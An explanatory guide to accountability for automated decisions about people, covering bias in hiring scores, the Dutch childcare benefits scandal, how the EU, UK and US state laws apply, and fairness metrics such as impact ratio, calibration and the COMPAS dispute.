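# Accountable AI in practice: bias testing, human review and redress for automated decisions about people

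## Automated decisions about people, and what accountability for them requires

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or produces a score, rank or recommendation for someone else to use in making one. Employers use these systems to sort job applications, lenders and insurers to estimate risk, and public agencies to check benefit claims. Some systems learn their rules from past examples, and others follow rules that a programmer wrote. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, counts both kinds in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The effect of a decision matters more to the person concerned than the kind of software behind it. A consequential decision is one with a legal or similarly serious effect, such as the refusal of a job, loan, home, benefit or treatment. Such a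 decision is accountable when an identifiable person or organisation has to justify it and answer for its effects.

### One application, from form to refusal

An employer that receives 10,000 applications a week might screen them with a ranking system bought from a vendor. The vendor is the provider, the organisation that builds or sells the system, and the employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses it to make decisions about people.

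One of the 10,000 applications comes from a bookkeeper who wants to return to work after four years at home with small children. The software extracts job titles, dates, qualifications and a postcode from her CV, compares them with patterns from earlier applicants, and gives her 61 points out of 100. The employer has set the cut-off at 75 because that leaves roughly as many candidates as its recruiters can interview, so her application gets the mark "not recommended". A recruiter sees her name, the score and the mark, and confirms the refusal. Five recruiters doing nothing else for one 40-hour week would have 72 seconds for each application. That evening she receives a standard email with no score, no reason and no mention of software.

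Every step in this sequence may have been lawful and correct, but the bookkeeper cannot find out whether it was, and the recruiter may not be able to either.

### Where bias enters

Discrimination law has terms for what might have gone wrong. A protected group is a set of people who share a characteristic, such as sex, race, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. If the software marked the bookkeeper down because she is a woman, that would be direct discrimination (disparate treatment in the United States). If it marked down everyone with a gap in employment, and this put women at a disadvantage without sufficient justification, that would be indirect discrimination (disparate impact in the United States). The exact legal tests differ from place to place, but the ways either kind of discrimination gets into a system vary little.

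To train the software, the vendor needs thousands of past applications, each with a verdict for the software to learn from. The most readily available verdict is the recruiter's decision at the time. If recruiters used to pass over people with career breaks, the software will do the same, even if nobody wrote that down as a rule.

The vendor also has to choose what the system predicts. The employer wants people who will do the job well, but no database records that, so the vendor uses something it can count, such as who got hired, who stayed two years, or whom the managers rated highly. If the managers rated people unfairly, a system could predict their ratings perfectly and still be unfair.

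Deleting sex from the data helps less than one might expect, because other entries stand in for it as proxies. The bookkeeper's four-year gap is one example. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a study of a Dutch benefits scandal, gives another, a postcode that correlates with nationality or ethnicity. Something similar happened in 2020, when the British exams regulator Ofqual standardised pupils' grades with an algorithm that relied on their schools' past results. The EDPS reports that about 40 per cent of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and that students from disadvantaged backgrounds suffered disproportionately.

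The choice of cut-off can do a lot of damage, even though it looks purely practical. Suppose men's scores average 60 and women's 57, both in a bell-shaped spread with a standard deviation of 10 points. With the cut-off at 60, half the men and 38 per cent of the women get through, so a woman's chance is about three quarters of a man's. If the cut-off rises to 75, the figures fall to 6.7 and 3.6 per cent, and a woman's chance is little more than half of a man's, although the software and the applicants are the same.

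The recruiter is the last step in the process. People tend to accept a machine's output even when they have reason to doubt it. Researchers have measured this tendency, known as automation bias, in a range of experiments. The EDPS argues that if a reviewer accepts a recommendation mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated. It advises deployers whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to treat that system as if it ran on its own.

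### Where the person stands

A person can oversee a system like this in one of three ways. With a human in the loop, someone must approve or can change each decision before it takes effect, as the recruiter does here. With a human on the loop, someone watches the system at work and steps in when something looks wrong, for example by pulling out a batch of applications that the software seems to have misread. The third way is to oversee the system as a whole. A personnel director might set its goals, read the monthly totals and decide whether the employer should keep using it, without reading individual CVs.

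The best position for a human overseer depends on what the person is there to do. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025), a legal study of the EU's AI Act, finds three fairness arguments for human oversight in the literature. A person may catch errors and bias, can bear responsibility, which software cannot because it has no legal personality, and can bring empathy. The study's example of empathy is a teacher who talks to a failing student and learns that the student is looking after siblings. Empathy needs somebody who reads the individual file, but bias against a group rarely shows in one file, so the director with the monthly totals is more likely to see it than the recruiter with 72 seconds.

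In any of the three positions, the person may have no real influence on the decision. Ofqual's external advisory group for its grading algorithm, for example, had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Meaningful human involvement therefore means review by a person who has the authority, competence and information to change the outcome before it applies. An override occurs when such a reviewer departs from the system's recommendation.

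### Four questions

Corrêa and colleagues describe accountability as actors' responsibility to justify their decisions and answer for the impact of their systems, with liability where the outcome is unfair. Accountability for a single decision requires answers to four questions.

1. **Who must justify it?** The employer refused the bookkeeper, but the vendor knows how the score came about. Each can point to the other.
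2. **To whom?** She has the strongest interest in an answer and the least power to get one. A regulator or a court can compel an answer, but sees very few cases.
3. **On what record?** Somebody has to have kept the data from her CV, the version of the software, the score, the cut-off and what the recruiter did. Otherwise nobody can reconstruct the refusal, let alone judge it.
4. **With what consequence?** Redress is the means by which a person gets a wrong decision explained, reconsidered, reversed and made good. An explanation alone would leave the bookkeeper better informed and still without an interview.

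### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Tens of thousands of families in the Netherlands went years without an answer to any of these questions. Amnesty International reconstructed the software's role in the affair from official documents, mainly a July 2020 investigation by the Dutch Data Protection Authority and the December 2020 report of a parliamentary inquiry.

The childcare benefit dates from 2005. Parents who work or study get back part of what they pay for registered day care, up to 96 per cent on a low income and a third on a high one. The tax authorities pay in advance and settle the exact amount afterwards, so a family can end up owing money. The poorest families receive the most, so they can also owe the most. From 2011, the government adopted harsher and more automated enforcement because it feared fraud, which left officials little or no room to consider individual circumstances.

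In 2013 the tax authorities added what they called a risk classification model. It checked each application or renewal against several dozen risk factors, gave points for every factor that applied, and totalled the points into a risk score. Its developers had compared past applications that counted as correct with those that counted as incorrect, so a new application scored higher the more it resembled the incorrect ones. The model also contained an algorithm that kept adjusting itself in use. Low-scoring applications went through automatically, and the highest-scoring ones went to an official for review.

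One of the risk factors was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", which gave parents without Dutch citizenship higher scores. The Dutch government told Amnesty in 2021 that considering citizenship did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty rejected this, and the defence is hard to follow, because a model that separates Dutch citizens from everyone else sorts people by nationality, even if it treats all non-citizens as one group. States may consider nationality when deciding who is entitled to certain kinds of support, but this benefit was open to every parent who lived in the country legally and worked or studied, and the model was meant to estimate whether a form contained mistakes.

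Officials also used nationality in ordinary database searches, outside the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality.

A human official reviewed high-scoring files and had the authority to label parents fraudsters, but received no information about why a score was high. The official therefore could not tell whether the score reflected a suspicious invoice or a foreign passport. The review also came too late to prevent the first harm, because payments stopped as soon as the model selected a family. The tax authorities were not neutral either, because they had to show that their detection methods seized enough money from supposed fraudsters to cover the costs.

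Once a family was selected, a missing signature on the day-care contract or a late payment of the parents' own contribution was enough for the authorities to reclaim everything, often tens of thousands of euros. Parents with the fraud label who had received more than €10,000 in a year, or who owed more than €3,000 in total, also got a finding of "deliberate intent or gross negligence" by default, without any check, and lost the right to repay in instalments. The authorities used the €3,000 threshold only to process thousands of requests for payment plans faster. Families fell into debt, and some lost their homes or jobs, or broke up.

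Parents could hardly contest any of this because they did not know what they were accused of. Those who asked which detail was wrong or which document was missing often got no reply, and the tax authorities consistently refused to clarify their decisions. Neither parents nor journalists, politicians or oversight bodies could get meaningful information about the model. The authorities had not assessed the risks to human rights before they introduced it, and supervision was too fragmented to work. Four government advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the design of the benefits system could quickly push people into serious financial trouble. The wider public learned of the affair in 2018. In December 2020 the parliamentary inquiry called the injustice unprecedented, and in January 2021 the whole cabinet resigned.

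The software caused less of the harm than most accounts suggest. Amnesty International itself calls the model "a small but important" aspect of the scandal and does not attribute all the harm to it. Officials could have applied the all-or-nothing repayments and the €3,000 rule using paper files, and the hard line on fraud predated the model by two years. The model selected which families faced those rules, partly by nationality, and neither the families nor the officials could examine how it did so.

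The count of victims has the same limitation, since it covers the affair as a whole. By the end of 2025 the recovery agency had assessed all of the more than 69,000 people who had applied for recognition, according to a February 2026 government letter in the records of the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. It had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, the government told the lower house in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). Each recognised parent receives at least €30,000, and the average after a full assessment is about €40,400. That comes to just over €1.7 billion in compensation. The whole recovery operation had cost about €6.9 billion by then, and the government has budgeted €11.3 billion.

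The operation has repeated some of the faults it exists to repair. A quick first check turned down 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later recognised, equal to a third of all recognised victims. At the end of 2025, 8,703 objections were still open. Courts had ordered the agency 17,937 times to decide a case by a certain date, and it missed 14,083 of those deadlines, nearly four in five, according to the Tweede Kamer document. Late decisions cost the agency penalty payments, but in June 2026 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, concluded that these no longer worked as an incentive. State Secretary Sandra Palmen, who runs the operation, called this worrying in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026).

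Poor records now also make it hard to tell whether parents were wrongly recognised as victims. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven people close to the assessments, reported that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises the findings, including that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings and that real victims waited longer as a result. Palmen disputes the report. Part of the dispute concerns parents who lost the benefit because they had supposedly not answered letters. She wrote in the Ministerie van Financiën letter that the surviving mail log can show that a standard letter went out, but not whether or how a parent responded. The agency would have to reassess every parent to settle the matter, which she has ruled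 out, so the true number of victims may never be known. Parents whom the agency has recognised will keep their money either way.

Compensation for further damage, such as lost income or a lost home, is the largest remaining task. More than 20,000 parents had claimed it by June 2026, and the government expects about 26,000 to do so eventually. Clearing the queue on one of the original routes would have taken another ten to twenty years, so the government is moving parents to faster ones and aims to finish by the end of 2027. That date is in doubt because one of the faster routes, a foundation, was settling about 300 claims a month in September and needed to reach at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). More people may also become able to claim. On 25 November 2026 the district court in The Hague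 published a ruling that the state is liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. Eight days later, three members of parliament questioned the government about it (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

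## Working out which rules apply to a system

Most rules on automated decisions apply only above some threshold, and the thresholds differ from law to law. A deployer can work out which ones it has crossed by asking, in this order, whether there is a decision about a person, whether that decision is consequential, how much the system contributed to it, where the people affected are, and when the duties take effect. Ordinary discrimination law has no such threshold. An employer that unlawfully rejects women is liable whether or not it used an automated system, so staying below every threshold exempts it only from the extra duties that apply to automation.

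### Whether there is a decision

Vendors often argue that their software only produces a number and that the customer decides. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this argument in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and passes the scores to lenders. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights of the individual factors secret, and argued that its customers made the decisions.

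The case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court held that calculating the score was itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the lender would have owed the applicant an explanation it could not give, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have owed the applicant nothing.

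The judgment sets no numerical threshold for "strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time, and an employer can measure how often a poor mark leads to a rejection. If its recruiters confirm 9,400 out of 9,500 "not recommended" marks in a week, it will struggle to argue that the ranking was only advice. Good software and careful recruiters could also produce a high rate of agreement, but that explanation is hard to believe when the recruiters have 72 seconds and no CV in front of them.

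SCHUFA ran its own scoring business, whereas the vendor of a ranking system often processes CVs on the employer's instructions. When it does, the employer is probably responsible under the GDPR for both the score and the refusal, and cannot send the bookkeeper to the vendor for an answer.

UK courts may take the judgment into account but do not have to follow it. The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), takes a similarly broad view. According to the law firm Wiggin, the ICO's draft guidance treats any conclusion or outcome as a "decision".

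### Whether the decision is consequential

The GDPR sets a general test of whether a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, and its preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. UK law uses almost the same wording. The AI Act and the new American statutes instead list what they cover.

Under the AI Act, a system is high-risk if it is intended for a use that the Act lists as needing special safeguards, such as filtering job applications, scoring people's credit or assessing claims for public benefits. The list in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. The list in the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), better known as SB 5, covers only employment decisions, such as hiring, promotion, discipline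 and dismissal, and leaves out scheduling and productivity monitoring.

Lists are easier to apply than a general test, but a system on one law's list may be exempt under another law. The AI Act's list includes software that targets job advertisements at particular people, while Colorado exempts advertising. Colorado also exempts some fraud-prevention technology, and an agency there with a risk model like the Dutch one might try to rely on that exemption. The AI Act's list, by contrast, expressly covers systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. Insurers and hospitals in Colorado have their own exemptions because other rules already bind them, but neither exemption covers hiring.

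Which laws apply also depends on the kind of software. The AI Act applies only to systems that infer how to produce their output, so it does not cover a rule a programmer wrote by hand, such as "reject anyone with a gap of more than two years". The GDPR covers such a rule, and so does Colorado's statute, which applies to any technology that turns personal data into a score, ranking or recommendation.

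These rules can also apply to a general-purpose chatbot, for example when a recruiter pastes in CVs and asks for the best ten. Colorado exempts a chatbot only if nobody contracts for, configures or intends its use in consequential decisions and its terms of use forbid that use. On the face of the text, the employer loses the exemption by using the chatbot this way. Under the AI Act, a company that puts a general-purpose system to a listed use can take on the duties of a provider, which are much heavier than a deployer's.

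### Real review in the EU and the UK

The laws differ most on how much the machine must have contributed to the decision. Article 22 covers "solely" automated decisions, but regulators do not read this as exempting every decision that a human signs. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes the article as restricting decisions taken without meaningful human involvement. The UK has put that reading into legislation. As the lawyer Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 there on 5 February 2026, and they define a decision as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement.

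*Where a small business should stop automating* (2026), Guildwise HQ's guide for small firms, summarises the ICO's test for what happens between the system's output and the final result. The reviewer must work through the decision and the inputs and outputs behind it before the result becomes final, and must have the authority and capability to change the result. Opening the file, glancing at the score and clicking "approve" is not enough. The bookkeeper's recruiter fails this test regardless of her job description, because she sees none of the inputs.

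Many real employers seem to fail it as well. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* (2026) draws on conversations with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It concludes that many of those using automated recruitment were probably taking solely automated decisions, with fewer safeguards than the law requires. According to the legal publisher Chambers, employers do not realise they are making such decisions. They thought the automation was supporting a human decision, when in law it was making the decision.

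The study also found that employers who review applications properly must do so for every candidate at the same stage. If an employer carefully reviews borderline scores but lets the software decide the rest, the refusals that nobody reviewed remain solely automated.

The employers took part voluntarily and the ICO did not audit them, so it has no percentage to support "many", and "likely" is its own word. Employers who volunteer to talk to a regulator are probably not the most careless, which suggests the problem is at least as common elsewhere. Guildwise HQ reports that the ICO has since written to 16 organisations that were likely using automated decisions in recruitment, and that all of them committed to act on its recommendations.

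UK employers still have no final guidance to work from. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is a draft that was open for consultation from 31 March to 29 May. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2026) expected the final version in the summer, but the ICO's guidance page still presents the March text as a draft. The uncertainty affects practice, and in a draft impact assessment from May, the ICO (2026) mentions evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

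The EU and the UK treat solely automated decisions differently. Article 22 of the GDPR forbids them unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The UK now generally allows them, provided that the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. It keeps stricter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. The ICO, as quoted by the legal blog Inside Privacy, describes the change as a move to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

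An employer with 10,000 applications a week might rely on the contract exception. In 2018 guidelines, the EU's privacy regulators used almost the same example, accepting that a business with tens of thousands of applications may need fully automated means to sift out irrelevant ones. They said only that it "may", however, so a strict court could ask why the employer did not hire more recruiters. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to remove that question by making the exception available even where a human could have taken the decision. An AI Act amendment that the Commission proposed at the same time became law in July 2026, but it did not change the GDPR, and in mid-October Rijo was still describing Article 22 as the governing rule.

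### Lower thresholds in Colorado, Connecticut and the AI Act

Colorado's statute applies when a system's output is used to "materially influence" a consequential decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise meaningfully altering how someone makes the decision. Incidental and clerical uses do not count.

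This test is the same whether or not a human makes the decision. If a recruiter reads the entire CV, thinks hard and then gives some weight to the 61 points, the score has probably still influenced the outcome. Human review comes later in the Colorado scheme, when a rejected person may request it. The state's attorney general may issue rules with presumptions and examples of material influence, which would help employers in borderline cases.

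The statute requires notices, records, explanations and an opportunity for review, and it leaves discrimination to existing law. Contrary to some news reports, it does not include the duty of reasonable care to prevent discrimination that was in the 2024 act it replaced. An employer could therefore comply with every provision without ever testing its ranking system for bias, although compliance would be no defence if the system turned out to discriminate.

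Connecticut's act uses the term "substantial factor", which it defines as one that "meaningfully alters the outcome" of an employment decision. It gives almost the same examples as Colorado: a constraint, ranking, score, recommendation or classification. Its wording is slightly narrower because it requires a changed outcome, whereas in Colorado it can be enough that a ranking changed how the recruiter decided. For example, software might give 20 points to an applicant for a bookkeeping job who has no experience with accounts, and whom any recruiter would have refused without the score. In Connecticut, the employer could argue that the score did not alter the outcome.

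The argument has little practical value because employers in Connecticut must notify applicants before the decision, when an employer cannot yet know whose outcome the score will change. The only workable option is to notify everyone the software will score.

Classification under the AI Act starts with the provider's intended purpose for the system. A system intended to filter job applications is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, however small its share in the final decision. The Act exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, including those that do not materially influence decisions. Its examples include narrow procedural tasks and preparatory work. But the exemption does not apply to any system that profiles people, meaning that it evaluates personal characteristics such as likely performance at work, as a CV-ranking system does.

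If the employer decided to review every application properly, at eight minutes each, it would need about 1,333 hours a week, or 33 full-time recruiters instead of five. Article 22 and its UK successors would probably no longer apply, but the AI Act and the Colorado statute still would, as would Connecticut's in most cases. To avoid all of these laws, the employer would have to stop using the score. Colorado exempts tools that only summarise or organise information for a human reader, as long as they produce no ranking, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the result. A tool that lists summaries with the "most relevant" candidates at the top produces a ranking, even if the vendor calls it something else.

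### Where the people affected are

The location of a company's headquarters rarely determines which rules apply. The GDPR binds organisations established in the EU, wherever the applicant lives, and some organisations outside the EU that target or monitor people there. The AI Act covers anyone who places a system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. It also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if someone uses the system's output inside it. The Act therefore applies to a vendor in Texas whose scores an employer uses to decide who gets an interview in Dublin.

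Colorado protects job applicants who live in the state and anyone whom a company doing business there assesses for an opportunity in Colorado. The bookkeeper would be covered if she lived in Denver and applied for a remote job with such a company, or if she lived in Kansas and applied to one for a job in Denver. Connecticut's notice duty concerns an "applicant for employment in the state", which could mean either that the job is in Connecticut or that the applicant is. The law firm Proskauer takes the cautious view that the duty covers employers who accept applications from Connecticut residents.

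An employer that hires across the United States must also follow the rules in California and Illinois. Illinois HB 3773, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids employers to use AI in a way that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, and bans using postcodes as a proxy for one. Employers must also tell people when they use AI in recruitment, promotion, dismissal and similar decisions. The law sets no minimum for how much the AI must have contributed to the decision. The details of the notice depend on rules from the state's human rights department.

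California has three overlapping regimes, each with its own threshold:

- Civil rights regulations, in force since 1 October 2025 according to the audit firm BABL AI, apply to software that makes an employment decision or merely facilitates a human one. They make evidence of anti-bias testing relevant in discrimination cases, as Connecticut's act does.
- Privacy regulations that the state adopted in September 2025 cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which is much closer to the European test. Businesses already using such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.
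- SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. An employer that relies on one "primarily" needs a human to corroborate the decision with relevant supporting information, as Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports. It takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026). Both accounts describe limits on discipline and dismissal and mention none on hiring, so a rejected applicant would seem to gain nothing from it.

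### From what date the duties run

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them shortly before that date because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The Act's outright bans stay in place. One of them, in force since February 2025, forbids most software that infers people's emotions at work, which matters for some video interviews.

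Older systems may never have to comply with the high-risk duties, even after the dates pass. If a provider put a system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only if its design changes significantly after that date. A system counts as on the market from the launch of the first unit of the same type and model. A vendor that sold its first copy in 2025 could therefore sell another to a new employer in 2029 without meeting these duties, as long as it had not significantly changed the design.

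Ranking systems rarely stay the same for four years, so a lot depends on what counts as a significant change. The AI Act's preamble equates it with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines partly as a change the provider did not foresee in its original conformity assessment. Older systems never had such an assessment, and it is unclear how a vendor that retrains its model every quarter should apply the definition. A deployer can at least ask the vendor for the date of the first sale and a log of changes since.

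Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. A benefits agency therefore has a final deadline for its old risk model, but a private employer with an equally old ranking system does not.

Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since May 2018. The UK's new articles are not retroactive, so a refusal from January 2026 falls under the old prohibition. Colorado's statute covers decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in May 2026 that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the statute (*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*).

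Since 1 October 2026, an employer in Connecticut cannot defend itself against a discrimination complaint by citing its use of software. The act's notice duties apply to an employer that "deploys" a tool on or after 1 October 2027. Because the act defines "deploy" as putting a tool into use, an employer might claim that a tool already running on that day is exempt. Proskauer treats the duties as starting on that date, which is the safer reading.

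Employers in the EU have little reason to wait for December 2027. In 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for unlawful automated decision-making and for telling people too little about profiling. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's privacy regulators, reported the fine in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. On 11 November the EDPB chose recruitment with AI as the subject of its joint enforcement action for 2027, according to the title of *Actualité du CEPD*, an announcement by the French regulator, CNIL.

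### One refusal in four places

Suppose the employer hires bookkeepers in Dublin, Leeds, Denver and Hartford, and the bookkeeper lives near whichever job she applies for. The employer has used the same version of the ranking system since 2025 and sends the refusal on 15 January 2027. The table compares the recruiter's 72-second confirmation with a review in which the recruiter reads the whole CV, sees the score and can change the result.

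| Rules | Test | 72-second confirmation | Full review | Position on 15 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | Decision "based solely on automated processing" | Applies | Probably does not apply | In force. The refusal is unlawful unless the contract, legal authorisation or consent exception fits. |
| EU: AI Act | System intended for a listed use, here recruitment | Applies | Applies | High-risk duties start on 2 December 2027, and reach this system only if its design changes significantly from then on. |
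| UK: Articles 22A to 22D | No meaningful human involvement | Applies | Does not apply | In force. The employer may automate the refusal if it provides the safeguards. |
| Colorado: SB 26-189 | Output serves to "materially influence" the decision | Applies | Applies if the score still carries weight | In force unless the lawsuit delays it. The employer owes her notice beforehand and an explanation within 30 days. |
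| Connecticut: SB 5 | Output is a "substantial factor" that "meaningfully alters the outcome" | Applies | Applies if the score changes the result | No notice duty until 1 October 2027, but the software is already no defence to a discrimination complaint. |

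## Choosing a measure of discrimination

Discrimination law protects the bookkeeper in all four cities, no matter how carefully the recruiter reads her file. To find out whether its ranking system discriminates, the employer has to compare results between groups. It can use several measures, and the same system can look fair on one and unfair on another.

### The main measures

Suppose that two groups, A and B, each of 1,000 people, apply for a job. The base rate is the share of a group that has the property the system tries to predict, here unsuitability for the job. It is 50 per cent in group A and 20 per cent in group B. In both groups, the system rejects 70 per cent of the unsuitable people, and 70 per cent of the people it rejects are unsuitable.

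| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable, rejected | 350 | 140 |
| Unsuitable, passed | 150 | 60 |
| Suitable, rejected | 150 | 60 |
| Suitable, passed | 350 | 740 |

The impact ratio shows whether the groups get the favourable result equally often:

impact ratio = pass rate of one group ÷ pass rate of the most favoured group

If 50 per cent of group A and 80 per cent of group B pass, the ratio of their pass rates is 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625. Under the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb from 1978, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Requiring a high ratio protects a group's share of the opportunities. An employer can calculate the ratio without knowing who could have done the job, and New York City makes employers publish it for automated hiring tools. But a system that chose people by lottery would also get a ratio of about 1, even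 though it ignored whether they could do the job.

The result also depends on whether passes or rejections are counted. At the bookkeeper's cut-off of 75, the impact ratio for women was 0.54, but the rejection rates looked almost equal, at 96.4 per cent for women and 93.3 per cent for men.

Suitable applicants have more reason to care about the false positive rate (FPR). A "positive" here is a finding of unsuitability, much as a positive medical test is a finding of disease:

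FPR = suitable people rejected ÷ all suitable people

In group A, 150 of the 500 suitable people (30 per cent) lose the chance of an interview, compared with 60 of the 800 in group B (7.5 per cent). A suitable person in group A is therefore four times as likely to lose that chance.

The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of unsuitable people whom the system lets through, and it is 30 per cent in both groups. In recruitment, a low FNR mainly protects the employer from bad hires. In screening for illness, a low FNR protects patients, because the false negatives are sick people who go untreated.

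A recruiter who sees "not recommended" needs to know how often that mark is right. This is the positive predictive value (PPV), the number of correct rejections divided by all rejections. It is 70 per cent in both groups, so the recruiter has no reason to trust the mark less for one group than for the other. But of the people who pass, 70 per cent are suitable in group A and 92.5 per cent in group B, so a recruiter might learn to be warier of the candidates from group A.

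Calibration extends this comparison to every score. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) calls a score well calibrated if people with the same score are equally likely to have the predicted property, whatever their group. A score of 61 then means the same for women as for men, which protects both the people who rely on the score and the people it describes. A calibrated score can still have unequal predictive value above a cut-off. If most rejected people in one group have a risk of 90 per cent and most in the other have a risk of 60 per cent, rejections in the second group will be wrong more often, even if every score is accurate.

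None of these measures protects a single person from arbitrary treatment. For that, the employer can check whether the system treats similar individuals similarly. Formally, the difference between two people's scores should be no larger than the difference between the people:

|score(x) − score(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

Someone has to define the function d, which measures how different two applicants are for the purposes of the job. If the employer decides that a four-year career break makes the bookkeeper a different kind of candidate from a man with the same qualifications and no break, her lower score passes the test. The system could still discriminate indirectly against women even if it treated every man and woman with a four-year gap identically.

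An employer can also calculate the group measures for a subset, such as qualified bookkeepers only. This often makes the comparison fairer, but restricting it to people without career breaks would completely hide the bookkeeper's problem.

### Why the measures cannot all be equal

In the example, the system is equally good at finding unsuitable people in both groups and equally reliable when it rejects someone. The fourfold gap in false rejections follows from the base rates. If p is the base rate and TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of unsuitable people the system finds, then correct rejections make up p × TPR of the group. For each correct rejection there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong rejections by the suitable share of the group, 1 − p, gives Chouldechova's formula:

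FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The false positive rate is 0.5/0.5 × 0.3/0.7 × 0.7 = 0.30 for group A and 0.2/0.8 × 0.3/0.7 × 0.7 = 0.075 for group B. The last two factors are the same for both groups, so the difference comes entirely from the base rates. When base rates differ, a system with equal predictive value for both groups must have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both.

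The employer could equalise the error rates by making the system worse for group B. If it wrongly rejected 240 of that group's 800 suitable applicants instead of 60, the false positive rate would be 30 per cent in both groups. The impact ratio would rise to 0.81 and satisfy the four-fifths rule. But another 180 suitable applicants in group B would be rejected, nobody in group A would benefit, and only 37 per cent of rejections in group B would be correct.

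The employer could instead let through 140 of the people it rejected in group A, chosen at random. That would bring the ratio to exactly 0.8 and the false positive rate in group A down to 21.6 per cent. On average, 42 of the 140 would be suitable, and the employer would pay to interview 98 who were not. Choosing these people because of their group could also amount to direct discrimination against everyone else.

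Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without any cut-off. They set three conditions:

- Scores are calibrated within each group, so that of the people given a probability of 70 per cent, about 70 per cent have the property.
- People who have the property get the same average score in both groups.
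- People who do not have the property also get the same average score in both groups.

A method can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Even approximate versions of the conditions require nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The proof makes no assumption about how anyone arrives at the scores, so an employer would face the same limit if a panel of recruiters wrote down the probabilities by hand.

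### The COMPAS dispute

Both papers responded to an argument about American criminal justice. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, Northpointe's tool for scoring defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating, while those who did reoffend were only about half as likely as white ones to have a low-risk rating. It concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants.

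Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating was right about equally often for both groups. A separate group of researchers showed that the scores were well calibrated. Critics also objected that ProPublica's threshold for "high risk", a score above 4, was too low, and suggested 7 instead.

Chouldechova reanalysed ProPublica's data from Broward County, Florida, which covered 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants scored in 2013 and 2014. She found that both sides' figures were correct. COMPAS was approximately calibrated and had equal predictive value for the two groups at cut-offs of 4 or higher, but its error rates were unequal at every cut-off. Within two years, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. Her formula shows that this difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants if predictive value and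 the true positive rate were equal across the groups. The true positive rate was higher for black defendants, which widened the gap.

The formula explains why the gap arises, but that does not justify the gap. Good calibration does not help a defendant who is wrongly classed as likely to reoffend. Chouldechova herself calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

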